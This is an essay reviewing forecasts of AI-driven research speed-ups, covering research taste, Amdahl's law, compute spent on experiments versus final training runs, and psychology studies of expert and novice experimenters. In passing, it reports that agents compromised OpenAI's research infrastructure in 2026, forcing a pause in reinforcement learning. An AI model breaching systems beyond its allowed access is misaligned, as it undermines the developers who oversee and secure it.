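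Researchers disagree widely about design. A speed-up of 1.15 would cut the time a project's experiments take by 13%, which hardly matters, while a speed-up of 5 would cut it by 80%. The researcher who thought that people already choose experiments well also argued that past experiments are a limited guide to future directions. If so, a better reasoner would learn less from old logs than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Others saw more room for improvement. One counted it as a bug when a researcher realises only after running an experiment that the question was misguided, and thought that avoiding such bugs would save a lot. Better reasoning could plausibly catch them before anyone runs the experiment.

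The sceptic in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks adds that any such saving happens only once. After researchers have made their experiments as good as possible, progress would slow again, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments. More efficient algorithms would partly offset this.

The best reply to the interviews is that the imagined copies were faster and more numerous than the employees but no smarter, so the guesses can't show how much less experimentation a more capable researcher would need. The sample was also only five people. Forethought found them through its authors' professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

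The guesses can now be compared with some real experience. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as would earlier have taken two. That twofold speedup is at the bottom of the guessed range of 2 to 20, but Anthropic still has human researchers, and its compute also grew.

### Lambert's doubts about rapid self-improvement

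Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that research depends too much on intuition for AI to speed it up enormously. His April 2025 article *State of play of AI progress* describes researchers poking around in data and starting big training runs on a hunch. When Lambert and his colleagues built Tülu 3, a set of open language models, they found that a small dataset for teaching a model to follow instructions also made it better at maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and doubts that a system built to raise one score would make many like it.

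A reader replied that forecasts of very fast progress are about AI that beats people at the whole job of AI research, including the messy parts. Developers could train for this by having AI predict the results of training runs, or by rewarding research ideas that improve small models. This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't acquire intuition, but both kinds of training need results from many runs. The AI would therefore get its intuition from experiments, much as Sourbut says people do.

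Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) argues that adding more AI agents will help less and less, until progress is limited by the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. It compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design for how much a job speeds up when only part of it can be made faster. If a project spends a share $w$ of its time waiting for experiments, and everything else becomes instant, the project can be at most $1/w$ times as fast. A project that spends a quarter of its time waiting can therefore become at most four times as fast.

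The limit holds only if the experiments stay the same. A researcher who needed half as many rounds of experiments would spend half as long waiting, and the limit would rise to 8. We therefore can't use Amdahl's law to settle whether better researchers need fewer experiments, because we have to assume an answer to apply it.

By September 2026, Lambert had come to accept that the cycle of designing and testing experiments could soon be ten times as fast, but he didn't expect the same for coming up with hypotheses and building intuition (Lambert 2026, *Where I stand on RSI*). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes better AI, which then does the same.) He was partly responding to a discussion between three AI researchers in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said there that a model that writes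 far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work gets stuck wherever the model's judgment is worse. According to a summary that Lambert published, Schulman still expected AI to make researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the company Baseten, expected that to take five to ten years, because researchers would still have to take in information and decide which experiment to run next.

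A month later, Lambert (2026) went further in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He finds it reasonable to predict that within two or three years AI will take over research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at least for choosing the architecture and data of today's kind of model. Hugging Face ran many of its small experiments to make such choices. But Lambert expects AI to take over this research largely by making experiments much easier to run, which could well lead companies to run more of them.

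## The view that skill multiplies the value of each experiment

Many people who forecast AI progress agree with the sceptics that nobody can skip experiments, but they expect a better researcher to get more out of each one. If a researcher gets twice as much from every experiment, the lab gains as much as if it could run twice as many.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use this view to answer the argument from Amdahl's law. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of a project's time and that AI can't shorten it. By Amdahl's law, the project can at most double its speed. But if AI picks experiments that are three times as valuable, the project can progress three times as fast even without saving any time, and this gain multiplies whatever speedup the bottleneck allows.

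### How the AI Futures Project models taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats research taste separately from coding, which lets a lab run more experiments. In simplified form, the central equation is:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} \times T \times X$$

Here $S$ is how efficiently a lab's software turns compute into capable AI, $T$ is taste, $X$ is the rate at which the lab runs experiments, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. A shortage of compute limits $X$, but $T$ still multiplies it.

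In this model, the median researcher at a leading lab has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.5. The project later asked 12 people about the gaps between researchers at different levels, and their answers roughly fitted this curve. But the model also extends the curve to AI that is better than any human, and no survey of human researchers can show whether that is realistic. Nine standard deviations above the median, taste would be about 45, before any allowance for the limits of intelligence.

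Even with unlimited coding, a lab of median researchers in the model would need about 7.5 times as much compute to keep up with a lab whose taste was 3.7. The multiple is larger than 3.7 because the model raises compute to the power of 0.65, so doubling the compute for experiments less than doubles what a lab learns from them. The faster the returns to compute fall, the more compute a given gain in taste can replace.

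### The survey behind the gap

The survey that Davidson cited comes from *Takeoff Forecast*. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as the best employee and one where everyone was as good as the median employee. The median guess among the eight who answered was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected it to go 4 times as fast.

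That figure includes engineering skill. For choosing experiments alone, the median guess was 3.25, close to the 3.7 in the later model. Real companies employ people of mixed ability, so they have less to gain than a company of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that going from today's mix to a staff as good as the best would give half of the gain on a multiplicative scale, which is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

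Eight guesses from the forecasters' friends about two hypothetical companies are weak evidence. Multiplying guesses about separate improvements can also overstate the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied their own guesses about everything that a large workforce of AI researchers as good as the best humans could improve, they got a 417-fold speed-up. They thought this was too high and settled on 25, close to two other estimates based on surveys. Similarly, the five researchers interviewed by Forethought made guesses about separate improvements that multiplied to about 14 on average, but they said about 5 when asked directly about overall progress. The 3.25 for choosing experiments may likewise overlap with the gains from other skills.

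Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the very high pay of top researchers. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives other reasons for this pay. Many top researchers manage teams, and some know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A company that hires someone for those results is partly paying for what another company learned by using its compute, so the pay gap probably overstates the gap in taste.

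Until *TasteVal*, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, forecasters had to set the value of taste by expert judgment.

### What a good ranking is worth

A simple calculation shows how better predictions could reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas and can test only one. Suppose also that the gains from the ideas follow a bell curve, so most are near the average and a few are much better. The best of the 100 ideas is then, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

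The researcher predicts each idea's gain and tests the one with the highest prediction. That prediction will also lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average prediction. But some of it is error, so the idea will usually do less well than its rank suggests. If the predictions have a correlation of $r$ with the true gains, the expected gain is:

$$\text{gain of the chosen idea} = r \times \text{gain of the best idea}$$

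Both gains are measured in standard deviations above the average idea. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) use this rule to interpret how well AI models predict results. The best model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the actual results, which gives a gain of about 1.75 when there are 100 ideas to choose from. A researcher who tested ideas at random and kept the best would need about 16 runs to do as well.

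| Correlation between predictions and true gains | Average gain of the top-ranked idea | Random runs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | about 6 |
| 0.7 | 1.75 | about 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | about 50 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 100 |

The savings rise steeply because exceptional ideas are rare, and someone searching at random needs many more runs to find a slightly better idea. Lifland had used a similar idea in a simulation from early 2024. According to *Pseudocode for the model*, a team with taste $T$ draws $T$ experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the one with the most value for the time it takes. A team with a taste of 16 therefore gets the best of 16 experiments while running only one.

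But the more ideas a skilled researcher tests, the fewer random runs each test replaces. If the researcher with a correlation of 0.7 tests the ten top-ranked ideas and keeps the best, the gain rises to about 2.4, which would take about 75 random runs. Each chosen run then replaces 7 or 8 random ones instead of 16. If the researcher tests the whole list, the ranking saves nothing.

A longer list increases the savings. With 10,000 ideas and the same correlation, the top-ranked idea would be as good as the best of about 170 random runs. AI that can easily write thousands of ideas could benefit a lot from this, provided its predictions are as accurate for the unusual ideas at the top of the list as for ordinary ones. They may well be less accurate, since there are fewer past results on unusual ideas to learn from.

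The calculation also assumes that every run uses the same resources, that thinking uses none, and that the ideas are independent. If the 100 ideas are ten small variations on each of ten ideas, the best won't be as far above the average. The 16-fold saving compares a good forecaster with testing ideas at random, a very poor method that few researchers use. The forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.7 gains 40% more from a single run than one whose predictions have a correlation of 0.5.

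### Where the savings run out

Noise limits how well anyone can predict the result of a single run. If different seeds cause as much spread in the scores as real differences between ideas do, even the predictions of someone who knew the true value of every idea would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured scores.

Noise also makes trial and error less efficient, because a run may get the highest score by luck. With that much noise, someone testing at random would need more than 90 runs instead of 16 to match a researcher whose predictions still had a correlation of 0.7 with the true gains. So noise can make good judgment more valuable, although it also makes that judgment harder to learn from past runs.

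Ranking ideas well also doesn't help if none of them are good. In 2016, a perfect ranking of 100 ways to adjust an LSTM wouldn't have produced the Transformer. The top-ranked idea can even be harmful, because the formula measures gains over the average idea, not over the recipe a lab already uses. If the average idea makes a model worse by two standard deviations, an idea 1.75 standard deviations above average still makes it slightly worse.

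Good ideas may also become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones. If only one idea in 10,000 works, about 99 out of 100 lists of 100 ideas will contain no idea that works. Ranking the ideas in those lists better can't help, so the researcher has to think of better ideas or many more of them.

In the AI Futures Project's model, improving taste speeds up research, while ideas getting harder to find slows it down. Suppose taste doubles $m$ times for each doubling of software efficiency. With the number of experiments fixed, progress speeds up if $m$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. The first outcome, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity, happens in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before, so the eleventh would take about six times as long as the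 first.

### Multipliers with and without a ceiling

Davidson's formula for compute bottlenecks treats smarter researchers as more thinking, which can't raise the formula's ceiling on the speed of progress. With $\rho$ at −0.2, that ceiling is 32 times today's speed. The AI Futures Project puts taste outside the part of the equation that compute limits, so better taste raises the ceiling. If the rate of experiments could rise at most 32-fold, taste that made each experiment 3.7 times as valuable would allow progress about 118 times as fast as today's. Much of the disagreement about compute bottlenecks therefore depends on where a forecaster puts skill in the equation, and neither Davidson nor the AI Futures Project has data that would settle it.

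Research taste must have a limit, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think it is very high. They guess that skill at choosing experiments could eventually be worth at least 1,000 times what the best humans' skill is worth. They argue that the best researchers are far ahead of the median, with no sign of levelling off, and that there is no reason human brains should be near the limit of what is possible. They admit this is speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

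Under the selection formula, a 1,000-fold gain is hard to get from better predictions alone. Raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.7 to 1 increases the gain from each chosen run by only 43%. Also lengthening the list of ideas from 100 to 10,000 brings the gain to about 2.2 times its original size. The increase could be larger if a few ideas are worth far more than the rest. For example, if the gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1 in natural logarithms, the same two changes typically multiply the gain by about eight. To reach 1,000, better researchers would mostly have to come up with kinds of ideas that aren't on anyone's list today.

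The multiplier's ceiling matters for forecasts. If it is low, a lab gets only the one-off gain that the sceptic in Forethought's note expects. If it is very high, each generation of AI could have better taste than the last, and progress could keep speeding up on the same chips for a long time. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from engineering, but allows that AI could improve faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste made development orders of magnitude more efficient. This may soon matter in practice. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, companies will probably have AI researchers in 2027 that they would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

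People who think skill multiplies the value of experiments agree with the sceptics that a lab with no experiments makes no progress, however good its taste. In the equation, progress is zero if $X$ is zero. They also accept that the number of experiments per finding could in principle become very small, as people who expect reasoning to replace most experiments believe. A lab with a compute multiplier of 1,000 could get the same results with 0.1% of the compute, which in practice would be close to replacing experiments.

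They concede less to Sourbut, who argues that taste becomes outdated as a field moves on. In the AI Futures Project's model, an AI's taste improves as the AI becomes more capable overall, and nothing in the model reduces it. If Sourbut is right, a lab that used better taste to run far fewer experiments would gradually lose that advantage.

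## Compute that gathers information and compute that builds the final model

Better research taste can reduce the compute a lab uses to learn things, but however good that taste becomes, the lab still has to train the model it releases. Hugging Face could have skipped its test of masking if it had already known that masking made almost no difference. But it couldn't have skipped any of SmolLM3's final training run, even if it had known exactly how well the model would score, because the point of that run was to produce the weights.

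Better algorithms and data can shrink that computation, though. One guess, from an essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Some of this saving only moves compute elsewhere. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the ability of an older model, BERT, and took 3% of the compute to train. But it learned by imitating BERT, so someone had to train BERT first.

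### What each kind of run is for

| Use of compute | What it produces | What a researcher who knew the answers could skip |
|---|---|---|
| Small comparisons | Information | All of it |
| Rehearsals at larger scale | Information | Nearly all of it |
| Final pretraining | Weights, plus lessons for the next model | None of it |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights and information | The test runs |
| Generating synthetic data | Training text and information | The test batches |

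Rehearsals check that a recipe still works on a bigger model before the final run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the checks before one big training run now take as much compute as training a whole model did 18 months earlier, according to a short summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*. If the compute for OpenAI's final runs had grown fourfold a year, as its computing capacity did in 2024 and 2025, such a rehearsal would use about an eighth of the final run's compute.

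Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts many tasks, which resembles experimenting, and training strengthens whatever worked. The model learns from these attempts through changes to its weights, so even a researcher who knew which tasks to use would still have to let the model practise on them. Researchers also use the same kind of run to find out which tasks or rewards work.

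OpenAI's figures for reinforcement learning compute include both uses, and events in summer 2026 show how easily compute can shift from one to the other. After agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During roughly that time, most of the compute in reinforcement learning runs on its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements.

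Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Most of the compute used to generate it counts as building the final model, because that model is trained on the text. But if a team generates text in five different ways and trains a small model on each version to compare them, it is running an experiment, and that compute counts as gathering information.

### How developers divide their compute

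Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, has made the best public estimates. It based its OpenAI estimate on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. The documents put that year's training compute at $3 billion and research compute at another $1 billion, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated $2 billion of research compute and $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute in total.

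Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had spent on the final runs of the models it released or announced over about a year. It thought OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour. The low ends of these ranges imply a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion. Epoch AI's central estimate for all the final runs together was about $500 million.

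*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
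| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

All three shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. That range is about a third of MiniMax's total spending on R&D compute. OpenAI's total relies on projections for the last quarter of 2024.

The shares are also of spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers debug, and chips sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's other R&D work got half as much computation per dollar as the final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of the computation instead of 9.6%. Some of the spending on experiments therefore goes to idle chips, and better scheduling could save that money without any new insight.

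The bigger problem is that the rest of the money paid for experiments, but also for synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu don't estimate how much went to each.

Newer figures don't settle this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, but doesn't break down the R&D half. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to reach about $9 billion that year, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The share going to final runs may therefore have fallen.

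These estimates also allow a crude test of the distinction. A company behind the leaders can learn from their publications, rumours, or the behaviour of their models, so it should need fewer experiments. But it still has to train its own model, so final runs should be a larger share of its R&D compute. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. However, Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error ranges.

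### How much compute fewer experiments would save

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and spends 20 on the final run and 80 on experiments. If better researchers need only a tenth of the experiments, the total falls to 20 + 8 = 28 units, a 3.6-fold saving. If they need none, the lab still spends 20 units, so the saving can't be more than fivefold. In general, if building takes a share $b$ of the compute and researchers need $1/m$ of the experiments, the saving is:

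$$\frac{1}{b + (1-b)/m}$$

However large $m$ becomes, the saving stays below $1/b$. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to compute instead of time.

| Building | Experiments | Saving with a tenth of the experiments | Saving with no experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 20 | 80 | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 55 | 45 | 1.7 times | 1.8 times |

The first row roughly describes OpenAI in 2024 if all its compute outside the final training runs went to experiments. The last row roughly describes the company if half of that compute instead helped build the final model, for example by generating synthetic data. The estimates allow either, so even someone who knew exactly how much better future researchers would be couldn't say whether OpenAI's compute needs would fall by a factor of five or by less than a factor of two.

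The limit applies to making the same model with less compute, not to how fast research can go. A lab that needed a tenth of the experiments could keep its 100 units and run as many experiments as before, learning ten times as much from them. Or it could scale up the experiments and the final run in proportion, putting about 71 units into the final run instead of 20. Labs seem to find uses for freed compute. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the compute for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed compute.

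The fivefold limit also assumes that building the model always takes 20 units. If researchers also use what they learn to halve the compute needed for the final run, the total falls to 18 units, a 5.6-fold saving. So researchers with more insight can exceed the limit, but only by improving the algorithms or data.

### Methods that work better at large scale

Only some of the 80 units go on small runs. Suppose 30 go on small comparisons and 50 on rehearsals. If better judgment cuts the comparisons to a tenth but every rehearsal is still necessary, total compute falls only to 73 units, a 1.4-fold reduction. The saving therefore depends heavily on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

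They can if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every size. To see when it doesn't, suppose the loss under an old method falls with compute as $AC^{-a}$, and under a new one as $BC^{-b}$, leaving out the error that no amount of compute removes. The old method then needs $G$ times as much compute to match the new one:

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,b/a - 1}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $G$ is the same at every size, so one small comparison is enough to measure it. If $b$ is 40% larger than $a$, $G$ grows about 2.5-fold each time compute grows tenfold. The new method can start out worse than the old one and overtake it later.

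The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is of this kind, and it grows even faster for a Transformer with later refinements. Epoch AI's essay reports that in tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the refined version needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times less at $3 \times 10^{16}$. The gain exceeds 20,000 times when extrapolated to $10^{23}$ operations. Most of it comes from the Transformer itself and the 2022 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The other innovations in the study added little, and their benefit didn't grow with scale.

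The essay calls this extrapolation heroic. Gundlach and colleagues used at most $10^{18}$ operations in any run, and less than $10^{17}$ for their LSTMs. Extending the two measured gains, which grow about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, gives a gain of more than 13,000 at $10^{23}$ operations. If the true growth were 2.2-fold, the gain would be about 3,500. The growth rate might also change at larger sizes. The study examined how well small runs predict large ones, but Gundlach told Epoch AI's essayist that the project was short of compute, so it had to rely on small runs.

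The study also leaves out post-training, and it uses an estimate from earlier research for the gains from better data instead of measuring them. Its results imply that efficiency improved 2.23-fold a year, well below the essay's guess of tenfold. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but scale-dependent methods probably explain only part of the progress.

A method whose advantage grows steadily with model size doesn't have to be tested at full size. Researchers can train models of several small sizes and check whether the advantage grows. They can also carry over some settings, such as the learning rate, from small models to large ones. Methods that do nothing below a certain size are harder to find this way. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of training a model to reason step by step, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on GPT-2.

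Small runs can also give misleadingly good results. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but not at large scale. A lab that relied on small runs alone would build these ideas into a very expensive model, so labs run rehearsals to catch them first.

### Whether large experiments have become rarer

In Forethought's note, Davidson replies, without giving figures, that progress hasn't slowed even though the world can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. The premise that fewer such experiments are possible is plausible for the world as a whole.

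It fits the leading labs less well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share a year earlier, so its compute grew faster than the world's. In 2024 it had about $4.5 billion of R&D compute left after its final training runs, enough for around 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as those runs combined. The next year its R&D budget nearly doubled, while its new flagship model took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could probably afford more near-frontier experiments in 2025 than in 2024, so its progress that year doesn't show that a lab can make progress with fewer experiments.

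Experiments have also grown enormously in absolute size, and large ones have become far more common over the past ten years. A lab with a million H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, could run dozens of training runs as large as GPT-4's at the same time, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Absolute size matters because if a method starts to work at a certain size, researchers need experiments of that size, however large the biggest models are by then. But Davidson is forecasting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, and that did not happen in the past decade.

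The evidence of continued progress is also weaker than it looks. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency rises whenever labs train bigger models, even if nobody discovers anything new. Some of the progress Davidson cites may therefore come from more compute, which the sceptic says progress requires.

One recent development favours Davidson. Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests better data is the more likely explanation. If researchers can keep finding better data or better reinforcement learning tasks with small runs, a shortage of large experiments would matter much less. It isn't clear how much they can gain this way, because the benefits of better data may also depend on scale. The essay estimates about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year once AI does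 the research, which is near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10–40%.

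## How expert and novice scientists differ in the experiments they run

Most estimates of how many experiments a better researcher could save are guesses by people who work in AI. Psychologists have counted experiments directly, by giving people with different skills the same problem and recording what they tried, though these problems are far simpler than training a language model.

### What a toy's repeat key does

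In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) taught 20 university students to program BigTrak, a toy tank that follows lists of instructions such as "forward 2" or "fire 3". They then asked the students to find out what its repeat key does. The key takes a number, N, and makes the tank repeat the last N instructions once.

Seventeen of the 20 first assumed that N was the number of repetitions. One student programmed "forward 2, repeat 2" and expected the tank to go six feet, but it went four. To solve the problem, he had to realise that N selects which instructions the tank repeats.

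Dunbar and Klahr describe two ways a student can work out what the repeat key does. One is to search among hypotheses, by thinking of other ways the key might work and checking them against the results so far. The other is to search among experiments, by trying different programs until the tank's behaviour suggests a rule. They called the seven students who found the right idea the first way "theorists" and the other 13 "experimenters".

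| Average per student | Theorists | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| Experiments without a stated hypothesis | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Minutes | 11.4 | 24.5 |

The theorists ran half as many experiments as the experimenters, and more than half of the difference came from experiments that the experimenters ran without a hypothesis. But Dunbar and Klahr labeled the students afterwards, according to how each one reached the answer. Students who thought of the rule early counted as theorists, while those who got stuck had more time to come across a revealing program and so be labeled experimenters. The theorists' low numbers may partly reflect how the groups were defined.

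A second study avoids this problem. Ten other students had to list every way the key might work before they ran anything, and five listed the correct rule. All ten then solved the problem, after 5.7 experiments on average, compared with 15.2 in the first study. The few minutes of thought may not account for the whole reduction, because the instructions also mentioned that other people had suggested many different answers, which hinted that the obvious one might be wrong. The five who hadn't listed the rule found it only after running a revealing program, as the experimenters had in the first study.

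A program is revealing when the hypotheses predict different results for it. If the program has one instruction and N is 1 or 2, all but one of the eight most common hypotheses fit the result. If it has at least three different instructions, and N is more than 1 but less than the number of instructions, only the correct rule fits.

Dunbar and Klahr also gave the problem to 22 children aged 8 to 11. About 17% of the children's programs were revealing, the same share as the adults'. Yet only two children found the rule, compared with 19 of the 20 adults, though 14 of the children said they were certain they had. The children tended to adjust their current idea to fit the latest result and forget the earlier ones. They had much of the same evidence as the adults but learned far less from it, which fits the view that skill multiplies the value of each experiment.

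### General skill and knowledge of the field

*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) compared psychologists who specialised in memory, psychologists who worked on other topics, and students. All of them investigated why people remember things better when they spread out their study sessions. One theory was that spreading out sessions links a memory to more contexts, which makes it easier to recall. The other was that people forget things more slowly when they encounter them at long intervals. The participants designed experiments on a computer by choosing settings for six variables, such as the time between sessions. They predicted the results, and the computer then calculated them from a model of memory.

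| Group | People | Average experiments | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory specialists | 4 | 2.8 | 36 |
| Other psychologists | 6 | 4.8 | 38 |
| Students with higher maths scores | 14 | 5.6 | 36 |
| Students with lower maths scores | 16 | 5.7 | 34 |

The specialists ran about half as many experiments as the students in about the same time, so they spent roughly twice as long on each one. But the study had only four specialists and six other psychologists, so the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance. Schunn and Anderson's test of that difference met only a very loose threshold, which chance alone would meet up to one time in five.

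The specialists' experiments were also bigger. An experiment that varies two things, with two settings each, needs four groups of volunteers, and one that varies three things needs eight. The computer simulated 20 volunteers per group. If the other psychologists typically varied two things and the specialists three, the other psychologists' 4.8 experiments would have used 384 volunteers and the specialists' 2.8 would have used 448. Similarly, a machine learning researcher could run fewer experiments and still use more compute.

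The specialists clearly reached better conclusions. All four worked out that the theory about contexts was wrong, and far fewer people in the other groups did.

Schunn and Anderson then separated general skill at experimenting from knowledge of the field. General skills include designing an experiment to test a theory, choosing settings far enough apart to show an effect, and recognising when a small difference is just noise. Both groups of psychologists were equally good at these, and much better than the students. For example, every psychologist mentioned the theories while designing the first experiment, but only 6% of the students with lower maths scores ever mentioned them while designing an experiment. After half an hour of collecting data, more than a third of the students judged at least one theory entirely by their own opinions.

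On field-specific skills, the other psychologists did no better than the students. The specialists knew that results in memory research often depend on the kind of test, so they were more likely to vary it. Unlike some of the others, they also never ran an experiment in which almost everyone remembered everything or almost nothing, which would have hidden any effect. A machine learning researcher would make the same mistake by comparing two small models on a benchmark that is too hard for both.

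This finding partly conflicts with *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a textbook chapter that attributes expertise to extensive knowledge and not simply to general abilities or strategies. The psychologists had picked up general research skills they could use outside their own specialities. Cleverness alone didn't explain these skills, since the two groups of students differed only slightly in them overall, despite average SAT maths scores of 728 and 586. If AI is similar, a model could become much better at maths without becoming much better at designing experiments.

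General skill also has limits. In *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise* (Schraagen, 1990), 19 people had to plan a study of what drinkers taste in Coca-Cola. Four had at least ten years' experience designing experiments on the senses, three had as much experience in other areas of psychology, and twelve were students.

The experts from other areas methodically divided the problem into parts, and some imagined what a study would find before deciding whether to propose it. One explained that if you don't know what you would do with the data, perhaps you shouldn't run the experiment. Reasoning this way saves experiments, much as Sourbut expects of a good reasoner. On average, these experts came up with three possible studies, beginners with one, and the specialists with about four.

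However, their plans were considerably worse than the specialists' (Schraagen, 1993, *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design*). Schunn and Anderson describe the plans as logical but unlikely to work for practical reasons. Nobody ran any of the studies, so the experts had no chance to find and fix the problems. A couple of trial runs might have brought their plans much closer to the specialists', but the experts would then have needed experiments that the specialists didn't.

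### Surprises in working laboratories

Schunn and Klahr (2000) note in *Multiple Space Search in Scientific Discovery* that laboratory puzzles last about half an hour, whereas real discoveries can take years and succeed far less often. In the 1990s Dunbar therefore observed molecular biologists at work and recorded their lab meetings. Unexpected results were common. The biologists usually suspected a mistake in the method first, and began to look for a new theory when related experiments kept producing surprises.

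That caution requires extra experiments, because someone has to repeat the work or add controls to find out whether a surprising result is real. Many surprises are mistakes, so skipping these checks would be risky. A researcher who could tell real surprises from mistakes using the existing data wouldn't need the extra runs. Machine learning has the same problem, since an unexpectedly good score may come from a new idea, a bug or a lucky random seed.

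### When to trust a researcher's intuition

Researchers often rely on intuition to decide which surprises to follow up and which experiments to run. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such intuitions are reliable. Klein had studied experts with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse, while Kahneman had mostly studied people's mistakes. They expected to disagree, but agreed that skilled intuition is a form of recognition and that it needs two conditions.

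Reliable intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain useful clues, and enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Firefighting meets both conditions, because burning buildings give warning signs and commanders see many fires. Long-term political forecasting lacks such clues, which is why experienced experts did no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers. The clues don't have to be perfect. Poker players can learn to recognise good bets even though they lose many of them. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because a wrong one can feel just as convincing.

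Small training runs meet both conditions fairly well. A researcher can repeat them exactly, change one thing at a time and get a numerical result. At a day and a half each, someone running experiments like Hugging Face's one after another would see about 240 results a year. Noise makes the feedback less reliable, but by no more than it does in poker.

Large runs are much harder to learn from because researchers do so few of them. Hugging Face's team ran more than 100 experiments for SmolLM3 but only one final training run. Researchers get little practice at judging which ideas will still work in the largest models. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some parts of their job but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts but bad at spotting fraud. A researcher with excellent taste in small experiments may likewise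 have poor judgment about what to scale up.

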